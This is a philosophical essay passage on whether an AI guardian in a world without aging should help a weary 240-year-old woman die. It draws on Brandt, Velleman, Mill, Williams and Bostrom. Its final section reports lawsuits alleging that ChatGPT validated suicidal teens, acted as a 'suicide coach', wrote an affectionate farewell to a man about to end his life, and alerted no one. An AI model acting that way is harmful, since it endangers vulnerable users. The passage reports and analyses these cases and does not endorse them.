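The patients in these cases were in the last phase of a terminal illness, and the philosophers deliberately took no position on requests from anyone else. They acknowledged that a state might deny a doctor's help to everyone who wants to die but is not terminally ill, claiming that these people, as a group, are very likely to be grateful later if someone stops them.

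But the argument about personal convictions doesn't depend on illness. The philosopher Felicia Ackerman has argued that if the brief supports assisted suicide for anyone, it supports it for every competent adult. Velleman agrees with her in *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), although he rejects the brief. Germany's constitutional court later reached a similar conclusion about the German constitution. If Ackerman is right, the only possible ground in the brief for excluding the applicant is the prediction that she would be grateful.

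That prediction is plausible for people in a crisis, most of whom do not go on to kill themselves after someone stops them. It is much less certain for a woman who has wanted to die for ten years. A government that can't tell these people apart has some reason to treat them alike, but the guardian has watched her for all ten years and can judge her separately. Also, if she lived another thousand years, she would probably be glad she was stopped in some decades and sorry in others, and it isn't clear which should count.

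### Brandt's comparison of futures

Even if the applicant has a right to decide, she might decide badly. The utilitarian philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for such decisions in *The Morality and Rationality of Suicide* (1975). He argued that a person considering suicide should compare the future in which she dies soon with the futures in which she dies later. Her suicide is rational, on his account, if she would prefer to die soon if she had all the relevant information vividly in mind and made no errors of reasoning.

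Depression interferes with this comparison. It can make good outcomes seem unlikely, keep a person from thinking of some futures at all, and make things she used to enjoy seem worthless. Brandt therefore advised people to put off the decision or, if they can't, to rely on how they felt about similar prospects when they were well. He also advised them to consider what they will want later, because today's preferences may not last. According to a library summary of the essay, Brandt considered many seemingly rational suicides shortsighted, such as those that follow a loss of wealth or status. He thought that others may intervene when a decision to die is clearly irrational, but that they are obliged to assist when it is rational. An applicant whose decision is rational would then have a claim to help, which she does not have under the Philosophers' Brief.

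She isn't depressed, and the guardian could describe her possible futures better than any doctor. Suppose it tells her that if she takes up breeding orchids, she will be happily absorbed in it within thirty years. She might believe this and still not want it, just as a person can turn down a happy life in a cult. Her present, fully informed preference is to die, but in thirty years she would prefer to live. Brandt wants both preferences to count, but his test doesn't settle how much weight each should get, and a guardian searching through thousands of futures will nearly always find one she would come to like.

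Contentment may also be the wrong thing to measure. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland's *Matters of life and death* point out that a project, such as leaving a large inheritance to her descendants, can give someone reason to live even if life offers her little satisfaction. Conversely, Cholbi (2022) argues in *The Rationality of Suicide and the Meaningfulness of Life* that a future full of pleasant experiences may contain nothing a person thinks worth doing for its own sake, which could give her a reason to die even though she would be comfortable. Kamm, in *The Rationality of Suicide*, considers whether people may rationally choose less than the best life open to them. If they may, the applicant could turn down a future that is good on balance, as she could turn down a better-paid job. She probably needs some such permission to choose less than the best, because in the guardian's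 world the balance of pleasure would nearly always favor living.

She has a prudent reason to wait, however. Burri (2019), in *The Option Value of Life*, compares dying to selling an investment that can never be bought back. While the future is uncertain, staying alive can be worthwhile even if the outlook is poor. Suppose the applicant thinks there is a one in five chance that her next century will be good. Otherwise it will be bad, and each bad year will cancel half a good one. If she had to live through the whole century, it would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20 good years, so she would do better to die now. But if she could find out after one year whether the century was good or bad, and die then if it was bad, waiting would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 19.6 good years.

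The argument for waiting only works if the applicant can still choose to die next year, so Burri treats the value of waiting as a reason to make assisted suicide and euthanasia available. If the guardian told her that this year was her last chance, she would have a reason to die then.

The benefit of waiting also depends on how much she learns from it, and after ten years she may learn little from another year. Yet if she could gain 1,000 good years, a bad year would be worth enduring even if the chance of improvement each year were only slightly more than one in a thousand. By this reasoning she should keep waiting indefinitely, and on average she would have almost a thousand bad years before the good ones began. Calling her irrational for declining that gamble would be harsh.

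### Rational suicide in old age

Clinicians have a similar dispute about their oldest patients. Some believe that a man of 88 who has lost his wife, his sight and his work can assess his future correctly and conclude that he would rather not live through it. Others suspect that doctors who agree with him have missed a depression, which is easy to do because old people often sleep badly, eat little and feel tired for physical reasons. They also worry, like the Dutch doctors' federation, that such agreement treats old people's lives as worth less. A social worker replied to the brief in a letter to The New York Review of Books. She wrote that many old people were already vulnerable to feeling that they were, or would become, a burden, and she feared that legal assisted suicide would add to the pressure on them to "bow out".

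The research that Cholbi cites links a sense of meaning to fewer suicidal thoughts in both old and young people. A clinician could take this as a reason to help an old man find something to live for. Cholbi accepts that people are good at finding new purposes, but he thinks that lacking them can also justify suicide, if the person is right that nothing ahead is worth his time. Someone can reach this point without being disappointed, like the Dutch people who feel they have already done what they wanted to do. The correlation is compatible with both views, and it doesn't show whether losing a sense of meaning makes people suicidal or the other way around.

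Rejuvenation would remove the usual argument for rational suicide in old age, that the person has only a few bad years left. Cholbi observes that mortal people who kill themselves choose only when to die, whereas someone who could not die of age or disease would be choosing death itself. A person applying for an assisted death could no longer argue that she is only hastening an inevitable death, and nobody could justify refusing her by saying that she will die soon anyway.

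### When staying alive needs a reason

Velleman (1992) believes that some patients should have help to die but that the law should not give them a right to it. In *Against the Right to Die*, he argues that even if nobody ever chose death by mistake, the right would harm some people who never use it and others who use it wisely.

He borrows from Thomas Schelling and Gerald Dworkin, who had shown how an extra option can hurt the person who has it. A night cashier is safer if he can't open the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. If he can open it, he should do so when a robber points a gun at him, but he would have been better off without the choice. A dinner invitation can have a similar but milder effect. Before it arrives, you can miss the dinner without doing anything, but afterwards you can miss it only by refusing.

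In Velleman's view, a right to die does the same to staying alive. People normally treat each other's existence as a given. Once a patient can choose death, her relatives can regard her survival as her own doing and expect her to justify it. This is hardest for someone who is ill and dependent, because many people think poorly of such a life and her family may be paying for her care. Even if they say nothing, she can guess what they have noticed. If she can't explain why she goes on living, she may fear that they will stop taking her seriously, and their company may be most of what she still lives for. She could then be right to choose death, even though she would have been best off if nobody had offered it. Velleman compares this to legalizing duels in a society obsessed with honor, where men would accept challenges only because refusing had become shameful.

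One reply is that suicide is already possible and hardly anyone has to explain why they haven't committed it. Velleman answers that what matters is how others see the choice, and that a formal offer changes this. The offer also helps some people to live, as it did eight of the Belgian psychiatric patients. Nobody has measured whether such people outnumber those the option harms. Many of Oregon's patients are concerned about being a burden, but that can't show whether the law or their illness made them feel this way.

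*'Alive by default'* (2019), a critical evaluation of Velleman's argument, describes the burden as falling on the patients whom a new law makes eligible. This suggests another reply. A law only for the sick implies that their lives in particular might not be worth continuing. A right that everyone had, as in Germany, would avoid this, though their relatives might still single them out.

Dan Brock objected that patients can already end their lives by refusing treatment. Velleman concedes that this option may be just as harmful, but he says the law must allow it because forced treatment is assault. He would also accept the harm from a right to die if he thought people had a moral right to end their lives. His argument therefore can't refute the view that people have this moral right. He has since written that his later work supersedes much of the paper.

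In the guardian's world, staying alive would already be a choice, because people would have to return repeatedly for rejuvenation. Each appointment could raise the question of why they wanted to continue. The guardian could make survival the default again by treating everyone who had not asked it to stop.

The pressure to answer that question could also be much greater than it is now. Today a family tired of looking after a grandmother knows that she will eventually die, and the junior colleagues of a professor who won't retire know that the professor will too. Without natural death, a job might open up only when someone chose to leave it, and a couple might have to wait for someone to choose death before they could have a child. Such couples might well wonder why a woman of 900 was still alive. At the present American suicide rate, a city of a million people would have about 140 suicides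 a year. If births only replaced those deaths, the city could have only about 140 births a year, compared with thousands now.

Some philosophers already think people can have a duty to die. John Hardwig, as summarized in *What Is a Death with Dignity?*, argued that as medicine defeats fatal illnesses, many of us will live on "demented or debilitated" and may owe it to our families to die instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that his argument concerns the fairness of the burden as well as its size. Rejuvenation would cure the debility, but the unfairness would remain if old people held places that the young could never get. Velleman's fear that a right to die will turn into a duty is therefore more serious when nobody dies naturally, even though fewer people would need care.

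None of this shows that the applicant is making a mistake. Refusing her on these grounds would protect other people from having to justify their lives, but she could reasonably ask why she should live another thousand years for that purpose. Velleman would prefer doctors to help in suitable cases without an explicit policy, so that nobody feels invited to ask. In a world with one guardian, this would leave every such death to the discretion of a single AI.

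### A value that is not hers to trade

In 1999 Velleman offered a different objection, which does not depend on how other people behave. It grew out of a dinner at which a philosopher defended his smoking by saying that the pleasure was worth an earlier death. Velleman was just beginning a year of chemotherapy, and the remark offended him, though he could explain why only later.

Velleman accepts that each person is usually the best judge of what is good for her. But he argues that what is good for a person matters only because the person herself matters, just as a means matters only because of the end it serves. Her own value, which Kant called dignity, therefore can't be one of her interests, and neither pleasure nor relief from pain can outweigh it. If she kills herself solely because she isn't getting enough out of life, she treats herself as something to exchange for benefits. Velleman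 thinks this is immoral for the same reason as selling oneself into slavery, and that helping her do it is also wrong.

He does allow some assisted deaths. Respecting something's dignity does not require preserving it for as long as possible, and can sometimes call for ending it, as when soldiers burn a tattered flag. When pain becomes so bad that a patient can think of nothing except escaping it, she is losing the ability to reason and choose that gives her dignity, and helping her die may be a way of respecting her.

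This exception would rarely apply in the guardian's world, where nobody has to fall apart in pain. The applicant can still reason well, so by Velleman's standard she is among those with the least justification for dying. But he says he isn't sure he would forcibly stop such a suicide, because people aren't automatically entitled to prevent an act just because it is wrong. The guardian could therefore accept his whole argument and refuse to help her without trying to stop her.

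Frances Kamm, who debated the question with Velleman, argued that helping someone to die can respect her as a rational being because it carries out her reasoned choice. Velleman answered that Kamm was assuming what she needed to prove, since the dispute is about whether the choice is rational. Kamm also pointed out that a painting has intrinsic value and its owner may still sell it. Velleman replied that a painting survives its sale, and that suicide is more like burning it for kindling.

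His replies are good, but the argument has a weak point. He adopts Stephen Darwall's definition of a person's good as whatever it would be rational to want for her sake. If death would be good for the applicant, then someone who cared about her would want it for her sake. Acting on that wish seems to be a way of valuing her rather than treating her as something to be traded. Velleman himself had two of his cats put down when they were suffering, and he thought this was just as well as kind.

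Her motive may not fit Velleman's objection either. He condemns dying solely to gain benefits or escape harms, and a woman who has finished what she lived for and sees no point in living another thousand years may be doing neither. He could say that she still fails to live up to her own value, but that is a conviction about the meaning of life, and the Philosophers' Brief denies that a state may enforce such convictions. Velleman answers that laws on killing, like laws on slavery, can't avoid expressing what a society thinks a person is worth.

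Hershenov (2016) objects instead that the theory permits too much. He argues that a person's worth comes from the kind of being she is and does not diminish when she can no longer reason, so Velleman's exception for patients who are losing their dignity fails. Removing the exception would make the prohibition stricter for patients today but change little for the applicant, whom the exception does not cover anyway.

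### Choices that cannot be undone

John Stuart Mill believed that society may restrain a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. But in *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that a man should not be allowed to sell himself into slavery, because we respect his choices for the sake of his liberty, and this choice would give up all future use of it. The argument seems to cover suicide too, though Mill was not discussing it, and someone who asks to die after aging becomes curable would give up more future choices than anyone now alive could.

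However, a slave goes on living and may want his freedom back every day, so the law would have to enforce the sale against his will. If the applicant dies, she can't later change her mind, so nobody will have to hold her to her decision. The guardian would come closer to enslaving her by keeping her alive with no way to end her life. Mill's exception is therefore a better reason to stop a woman of 30 from signing away her right to die than to stop a woman of 240 from using it.

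Joel Feinberg developed Mill's view in *Harm to Self* (1986), where he defended soft paternalism, which permits interfering with a choice only to find out whether it is informed and voluntary, or to stop it if it is not. Mill's example was a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A passer-by may seize him if there is no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist would let him go, while a hard paternalist would hold him back for his own good.

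Feinberg thought that a choice should be more clearly voluntary when the possible harm is harder to reverse. This justifies very careful checks before a suicide, but it must be possible to pass them. The guardian has ten years of evidence about the applicant, and if that evidence shows no confusion or pressure, soft paternalism gives it little reason to keep holding her back.

The applicant can release the guardian from any duty to save her, unless Velleman is right that her life isn't hers to give up. In a lecture in the Tanner Lectures archive (2024), Feinberg explains that a claim-right to life obliges others to rescue a person when they can do so without danger. The guardian is never in danger, so on this account it would have to rescue everyone. But the holder of a claim can usually release others from the duty, as a creditor can cancel a debt.

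Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a way to challenge this. Parfit held that we are connected to our future selves mostly by memory, character and intention, and that these ties weaken over time. He described a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it in fifty years. The boy treats his older self much as people treat strangers, so Parfit suggested that we could criticize him for wronging someone else. Stopping him would then protect another person, and even Mill allowed interference for that purpose. The applicant might have little in common with the woman she would be at 1,200, and perhaps she has no more right to end that woman's life than a stranger's.

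But the old smoker will exist and have cancer, whereas the woman of 1,200 will exist only if the applicant stays alive. Preventing her existence is more like deciding not to have a child than like injuring one, and few people think anyone must have a child just because the child would be happy. The applicant would also have to live through centuries she doesn't want for the sake of this near-stranger.

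Parfit's idea can even weaken the case for interference. Burri mentions a related view, which Jeff McMahan defends, that a person has less of an interest in her future the weaker her psychological ties to it are. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that people keep 90% of what matters to them each decade, and count each future year in proportion to what remains. Someone with exactly 40 years left then has the equivalent of about 33 full years. The applicant's average of 1,400 years counts as only about 89, because her distant centuries count for almost nothing. She stands to lose less than three times as much as the other person, although she has 35 times as many years ahead. The 90% figure is invented, but any steady loss would make the far future matter less.

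If the guardian rejects this discounting and counts every year equally, that should include years the applicant doesn't want. Refusing a woman of 80 today might keep her alive against her will for ten years, while refusing the applicant could do so for 1,400. But the guardian can reverse a refusal at any time, unlike a death, so the applicant's long future is a better argument for refusing her this year than for refusing her permanently. To refuse her again next year, the guardian would need some reason to think she might still change her mind.

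## The Makropulos case: whether an endless life gives reason to end it

In *The Makropulos case*, a 1973 essay, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that it is a good thing we are not immortal, because a human being who lived forever would sooner or later run out of reasons to go on. If he was right, the applicant may have no reason to change her mind, because she has discovered what everyone would discover after living long enough.

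### Elina Makropulos

Williams borrowed his example from a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos is 42 when her father gives her an elixir that keeps her at that age for 300 years, after which she can take it again or let herself die (Philosophical Disquisitions, *Would Immortality Be Desirable?*, 2012). Williams gives her age as 342, though Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin note in *Immortality and Boredom* (2014) that she is 337 in the play. By then she is cold and bored, and nothing that happens matters to her. She refuses the elixir and dies.

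Her elixir wears off, as rejuvenation does, but she has no guardian that could keep her alive anyway.

Fileva mentions that in Čapek's play Makropulos still fears death, even though she laughs when another character burns the formula for the elixir. A person can apparently lose her reasons for living without wanting to die.

### Reasons to go on living

Williams began with the desires that give people a reason to stay alive. Many desires can't, because people have them only on the assumption that they will be alive. A woman wants dinner tonight, and a dentist if her tooth hurts, but if she were seriously considering suicide, needing a dentist next week wouldn't decide whether she went on living. Williams called such desires conditional on being alive.

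A desire to finish a novel or to see a daughter grow up gives a person a reason to stay alive. Williams called such desires categorical. They needn't be grand, and people seldom notice them while life is going well. On his account, death is usually a misfortune because it prevents what the person most wanted to live for. He therefore had nothing against long lives as such. He thought death comes too early for people who still have categorical desires and can come too late for people who have outlived them.

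Williams then set two requirements that an endless future must meet for someone to have reason to want it. It must clearly be she who lives that future, and the life must fit the aims that now make her want to survive at all.

If her character stays roughly the same, as Makropulos's did, she will find only certain things worth doing, and in endless time she will have done them all. Williams thought everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of 42 with that character had already happened to Makropulos. With no categorical desires left, she was permanently bored.

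If the woman's character changes so that new things interest her, she may escape boredom, but her future will no longer serve the aims she has now. Williams's point holds even if she remains the same person, though people often summarize it as saying that she would cease to be herself. At 1,200, the applicant could have the same body and remember her whole life, and so be the same person, yet care about nothing that she cares about today. A series of lives, each forgotten before the next begins, would fail for a more basic reason, since it is unclear that the same person would live them all.

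### Aims that change

The part of the argument about change seems to count against ordinary lives too. A ten-year-old girl who wants to train horses may become a sixty-year-old tax judge who loves her work, and nobody thinks the girl had no reason to live to sixty. Gorman observes that critics often accuse Williams of demanding more from an immortal life than from a mortal one. Gorman's reading avoids that objection but supports only a weaker conclusion. On this reading, a few people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

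People with rejuvenation choose only to live until the next treatment, rather than choosing eternity all at once. If the applicant keeps 90% of what matters to her each decade, as in the earlier illustration, the next decade will always serve most of her current aims, however strange the next millennium would seem to her. So the change in her character gives her little reason to refuse the next treatment. Boredom is the more serious threat, because it could ruin even the next decade.

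### Pleasures that people can repeat

In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), John Martin Fischer distinguished pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove that she can has no reason to climb it again, but people return to good food, music and sex all their lives. According to *Against Professional Philosophy* (2020), Fischer thinks people would tire of these pleasures if they repeated them mechanically. But he sees no reason why people couldn't enjoy them forever if they spaced them out properly.

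The number of pleasures she needs depends on how quickly each one recovers, not on how long she lives. If a piece of music became fresh again after five years, about 1,800 pieces would give her one a day forever. This would fail if recovery took longer each time. If the gap began at five years and doubled after every hearing, she could enjoy a piece at most nine times in 1,400 years and would keep needing new ones. The guardian could compose them, although there may be a limit to how much music is both new and worth hearing.

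Williams could answer that these are mostly conditional desires. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), his book about life after every practical problem has been solved, Bostrom suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*). This is plausible, but few people want to stay alive for the sake of tea. The applicant could enjoy every cup and still see no reason to go on living for the next one.

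Mortality Matters, a podcast about death, discusses a way around this problem. The philosophers Bradley and McDaniel argued that no single kind of desire can meet all of Williams's requirements for categorical desires. Fischer's defenders could stop appealing to desires and say that hearing good music is valuable in itself, so repetition doesn't use up its value. That would show that the applicant's future contains a great deal of good, but it wouldn't give her any interest in that future, which she would have to live through either way.

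### Desires that might never run out

Some categorical desires may have no end. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and might never finish. *Mortality Matters* argues, however, that Fischer overestimates how many projects would remain unfinished in endless time.

The scientist's prospects are worse in the guardian's world. In a passage from *Deep Utopia* quoted in a steve.blog review (2024), Bostrom predicts that life will be most interesting, objectively, around the arrival of superintelligence. It may stay that way for a decade or so and then become far less interesting than in any stagnant period of history, because the most important discoveries will have been made. The reviewer disagrees, arguing that every new idea combines earlier ones and the combinations never run out. Even if the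 reviewer is right, the guardian would probably reach each new idea long before a human scientist. She could no longer live for being the first to discover something, though she could still want to understand what the guardian had found, as students today enjoy two-thousand-year-old proofs.

Love and friendship are better candidates. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish desires about one's own experiences from desires about other people, such as wanting one's child to enjoy a warm cookie. Other people keep changing, so desires about them may stay interesting for longer than desires about oneself. The guardian could provide the cookie, but Bostrom said in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024) that if one person wants another to do something herself, no machine can do it in her place. If a daughter wants her mother to write the speech for her wedding, the mother has a reason to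 write it herself. Such reasons could last as long as the relationship does. They could also burden the applicant, who might stay alive for centuries mainly because others wanted her to.

### Boredom as a condition of the person

In *Immortality Without Boredom* (2009), Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa argued that Williams treated two kinds of boredom as one. Situational boredom is boredom with a particular thing, such as a lecture or a job, and it ends when the situation changes. Habitual boredom is an inability to take much interest in anything. Repetition can cause situational boredom, but that doesn't make a whole life pointless. Habitual boredom might make a life pointless, but they found no reason to think that a long life must produce it, since psychological research suggests that it depends largely on personality.

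Elpidorou reviews some of this research in *The Good of Boredom*. People who are easily bored also tend to be more depressed, anxious, apathetic and lonely. If Makropulos's boredom was of this kind, she may have needed treatment more than death. However, these are correlations among people with ordinary lifespans, and Makropulos might have done everything that could interest her, which a bored man of thirty has not.

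Williams could also reply that he thought of this boredom as something close to a perception that one's surroundings no longer offer anything, and not merely as a mood. On that view, a bored person can be right or wrong about her situation, and a person who isn't bored may not be thinking about it enough.

No existing evidence can settle whether time alone would cause such boredom. Even the oldest people in the Dutch PERSPECTIEF survey had lived less than half as long as the applicant. The guardian could learn more from the applicant's history. If she was already bored at 25, her temperament probably explains it. If she was absorbed in one thing after another for more than two centuries and then found that nothing new held her attention, she fits Williams's description much better.

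### Scheffler on running out of time

Samuel Scheffler agreed with Williams in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that living forever would be bad for us, but he didn't think boredom was the main problem. He argued that people value things as they do because their time is limited. A woman who gives up becoming a cellist to train as a surgeon shows how much surgery matters to her. If she could take up the cello in the next century, she would give up very little. Scheffler also thought our idea of a human life depends on its passing through stages and on the possibility of illness, danger and loss. A being with none of these wouldn't have a longer human life, and it is unclear whether we could call its existence good.

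This argument is partly convincing, since someone who always has more time may find it hard to care what she does with this year. But some things are scarce even for people who never die. Her daughter is four for only one year, and a friend who needs her tonight may not need her tomorrow. She could still have to choose how to spend her time, and could still regret her choice.

Rejuvenation alone would leave people exposed to plenty of danger, and their lives would still be finite, at an average of 1,400 years. The guardian would remove the danger, and if it never let anyone die, it would also remove the limit. Scheffler's argument therefore counts more heavily against a guardian that prevents every death than against the cure for aging. Giving people permission to die wouldn't fully answer him, because people who could choose when to die would still have no set limit on their time.

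Bostrom briefly suggests restoring some danger in "utopia-free zones", places without rescue machines. Someone could climb Everest there and die if she fell. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if the climber lies injured in a crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice. A word agreed in advance could summon help, but it might make the climb too safe to serve its purpose. Such a zone would let the applicant die without anyone's assistance, if the guardian allowed her to enter it for that reason.

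### Whether boredom could be engineered away

Sufficiently advanced technology could presumably remove boredom by changing the brain. In *Infinite boredom?*, a mailing list post from the 1990s, Bostrom suggested that advanced minds could keep their curiosity at whatever level was useful and switch on pleasure directly. Intellectual novelty might matter much less to them than it does to people now.

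In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers what such people would still lack. Chace writes in a review of the book that they could abolish boredom but not boringness. The example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who rewires his own mind to delight in carving furniture legs. He has carved hundreds of thousands and is never bored, but his life is extremely boring. The essay *Complex Novelty* calls the passage "utterly horrifying" and treats it as an example of how not to design a future.

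Bostrom doesn't think a life without new discoveries has to resemble Peer's. He compares it to a living kaleidoscope, whose rules stay fixed while the patterns keep changing. He would also combine pleasure with beauty, understanding, and games in which people set themselves goals and forbid the easy ways of reaching them. Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, finds this promising but points out that Bostrom never explains how to weigh rich experience against a loss of meaning. Without that explanation, we can't tell whether these pleasures would make up for the lost meaning.

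None of this would answer Williams if the treatment only stopped a person from feeling bored. If boredom is a way of perceiving that life has nothing left to offer, then removing the feeling would stop her from noticing this, but it would still be true. A better treatment would give her new categorical desires. Peer seems to have one, since he presumably wants to live in order to carve.

Giving someone new desires must also meet Williams's other requirement, that the future serve the aims the person has now. A man who loves his life but feels his interest fading might ask the guardian to make him curious again. This treatment seems to meet the requirement because it serves an aim he already has. The applicant has no such aim. If the guardian gave her a passion for table legs, the resulting woman would be glad to be alive, but nothing in her life would serve any aim the applicant has today.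 Engineering new desires could therefore solve the problem for people who ask for it, but not for her.

A gentler treatment would be for the guardian to erase the applicant's memory of the last two centuries, which would make every book and city new to her again. An Astral Codex Ten post describes a more extreme version, in which a person spends a century as Napoleon with little or no memory of their real life. This comes close to the series of forgotten lives that Williams thought a person had no reason to want. A friend might feel that the applicant had died anyway and that someone else was now living her life.

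### What this means for her request

If Williams is right, the applicant's weariness may be an accurate judgment rather than a symptom. His view would also settle how much weight to give the happiness she would feel after thirty years of breeding orchids, a question Brandt left open. For Williams, that happiness gives her a reason to wait for it only if it connects with something she wants now.

Everyone who lived long enough would eventually reach her position. New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death?* (2019) asks readers whether they would take an elixir if they could never reverse it and never kill themselves. Makropulos didn't face that choice, because her elixir wore off. A guardian that prevented every death would in effect give everybody the irreversible elixir, and if boredom is inevitable, they would all end up bored and unable to die. If people could choose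 to die, nobody would need to take the bet that Gorman warns against. They could live for as long as they found it worthwhile and end their lives if they turned out not to be among the lucky few. So Williams's argument, which he directed against immortality, works better as an argument for letting people choose to die.

Williams's argument doesn't prove that the applicant has run out of categorical desires. He gave no age at which this happens, and 240 might be far too early for most people. Losing every reason to live also wouldn't by itself give her a reason to die, since someone with only conditional desires might live on quite comfortably. She needs a further reason, such as finding the emptiness hard to bear or simply preferring that her life have an end.

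If Fischer is right, her weariness is more likely to be treatable. She may have crowded her pleasures together, neglected her friends or been prone to boredom all her life. The guardian would have good reason to suggest remedies, as she would to listen. But even if an endless life can be good, as Fischer claims, a particular long life may have stopped being good for the person living it. His claim also leaves open who should decide. C, the patient who refused dialysis in England, knew that she could get better, and the judge still left the decision to her.

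Defenders of long life seldom want to force it on people. Fischer prefers what Mortality Matters calls medical immortality, an indefinite extension of life in which death remains possible. Thinking Complete's *Is death bad?*, whose author has been horrified by death since childhood, supports letting people postpone death, perhaps indefinitely, but opposes compulsory immortality. Fileva suspects that Williams and Čapek were making the best of a short life because no other was available, but she too defends only the choice to live longer.

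She also argues that nobody may force another person to live through an unwanted day, and that keeping an unwilling person alive forces many such days on them. Taken strictly, this would rule out stopping someone in a crisis for even one night, which is hard to accept because most such crises pass. The argument is far more persuasive when permission to die is refused indefinitely. In the applicant's case, 1,400 years would be about half a million unwanted days.

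## What today's AI systems do when a user wants to die

No AI today could keep the applicant alive for another half a million days. But people already tell chatbots that they want to die, and chatbot companies have had to decide how their programs should respond.

### An exception made on the spot

In September 2025, Tucker Carlson raised the question with Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to The Singju Post's transcript (2025), Altman said that "of course" ChatGPT's official position is that suicide is bad. Carlson pointed out that assisted dying is legal in Canada and Switzerland, and asked whether ChatGPT could ever support suicide where the law allows it.

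Altman could imagine an exception for a terminally ill adult in a country where assisted dying is legal. ChatGPT might explain the law, what the person could do and why they might not want to do it. It could say that an assisted death was "in your option space" without recommending one. Altman warned that he was thinking on the spot and might change his mind. He then said that ChatGPT shouldn't be for or against things, which is hard to reconcile with an official position that suicide is bad.

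Altman's example is also narrower than the principle he gave for it, respect for each society's laws. Roytburg (2025), in *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’*, names Canada and Germany as countries where the exception might apply. But if ChatGPT followed local law there, it would have to give the same information to a Canadian with chronic pain and to a healthy German, neither of whom is dying. Altman's exception is closer to Oregon's rule, under which the applicant would not qualify.

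It also matters who brings up assisted dying. If a dying woman asks about the law in her country, refusing to answer would do little to protect her. But if she asked only about her painkillers and ChatGPT told her about assisted dying, it would be doing what Canada's Bill C-260 would forbid government employees to do. Velleman's worry that offering people the option to die makes them justify staying alive would also apply, and a chatbot can make that offer to millions of people.

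Altman favored stricter rules for young users. At the time, ChatGPT urged suicidal users to call a hotline but did not alert anyone itself. He thought it would be "very reasonable" to call the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and OpenAI can't reach the parents, though this was not yet the company's final position. He also suggested that ChatGPT should refuse to give minors and fragile adults information about suicide methods, even if they say it is for a story or medical research.

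### Adam Raine

Two weeks before the interview, Matthew and Maria Raine had sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from the people who loved him and became his suicide coach. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports their claim that ChatGPT validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts".

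According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, they accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT defectively and failing to warn users about it. One of their claims is strict product liability, which would require them to show that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect contributed to Adam's death, but not that OpenAI was careless. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

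OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that, if anything can be called a cause of the death, Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to it. It also says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That helps OpenAI show that ChatGPT didn't ignore the danger, but it helps much less in explaining why the conversations went on, since a teacher who had sent a boy to the school counselor a hundred times would have called his parents long before.

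"Unforeseeable" is the weakest part of the defense. Altman told Carlson that about 15,000 people worldwide kill themselves each week, and that if a tenth of them use ChatGPT, some 1,500 may have talked to it first. He was guessing, and he said this after Adam had died, but OpenAI could have made the same estimate earlier.

Four other suits make the more serious allegation that OpenAI broke California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The state makes an exception for doctors who help terminally ill adults to die, under a law modeled on Oregon's. One of the suits concerns Zane Shamblin. When he told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, it wrote him an affectionate farewell. He was 23, so his family's case can't rest on his age. But nobody had checked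 whether he was deciding freely, knew the alternatives or had a lasting wish to die, and even German law requires all three.

No verdict had come by December 2026. In February, a judge joined the Raines' case to 11 others, against their wishes and with OpenAI's support, and paused all of them until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). The group has since grown to 33 cases under Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a service, strict product liability won't apply and the families will have to prove negligence. Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, accusing it of calling its products safe when they could, among other harms, promote suicide or fail to discourage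 it (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

### Mathias Habib

One of the newer cases involves the kind of conversation the applicant might want to have. Mathias Habib was 15 and lived in Lebanon. In January 2026 he decided to read the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. Over the next three months, his parents allege, it led him to Nietzsche, existentialism and nihilism. At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, he asked it directly about ending his life. He died 23 days later, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

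The parents say ChatGPT knew his age and alerted no one. "I was asleep in the same house, yet it didn't wake anyone up," his mother said. No court has tested these allegations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that Mathias wrote "the flourishing mind suffers" on the back of a painting, and that his father traces the idea to these conversations. The inscription fits the father's account, but it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused Mathias's despair or only gave him words to describe it.

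A philosophy teacher can discuss Seneca's suicide with a class of teenagers, and most of them will be fine. But she would notice if one boy stopped asking about Seneca and began asking about himself. A rule against discussing the philosophy of suicide would be too broad, since it would stop her from teaching the subject and do little for the boy, who would need someone to notice the change and tell his parents.

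### What the written rules require

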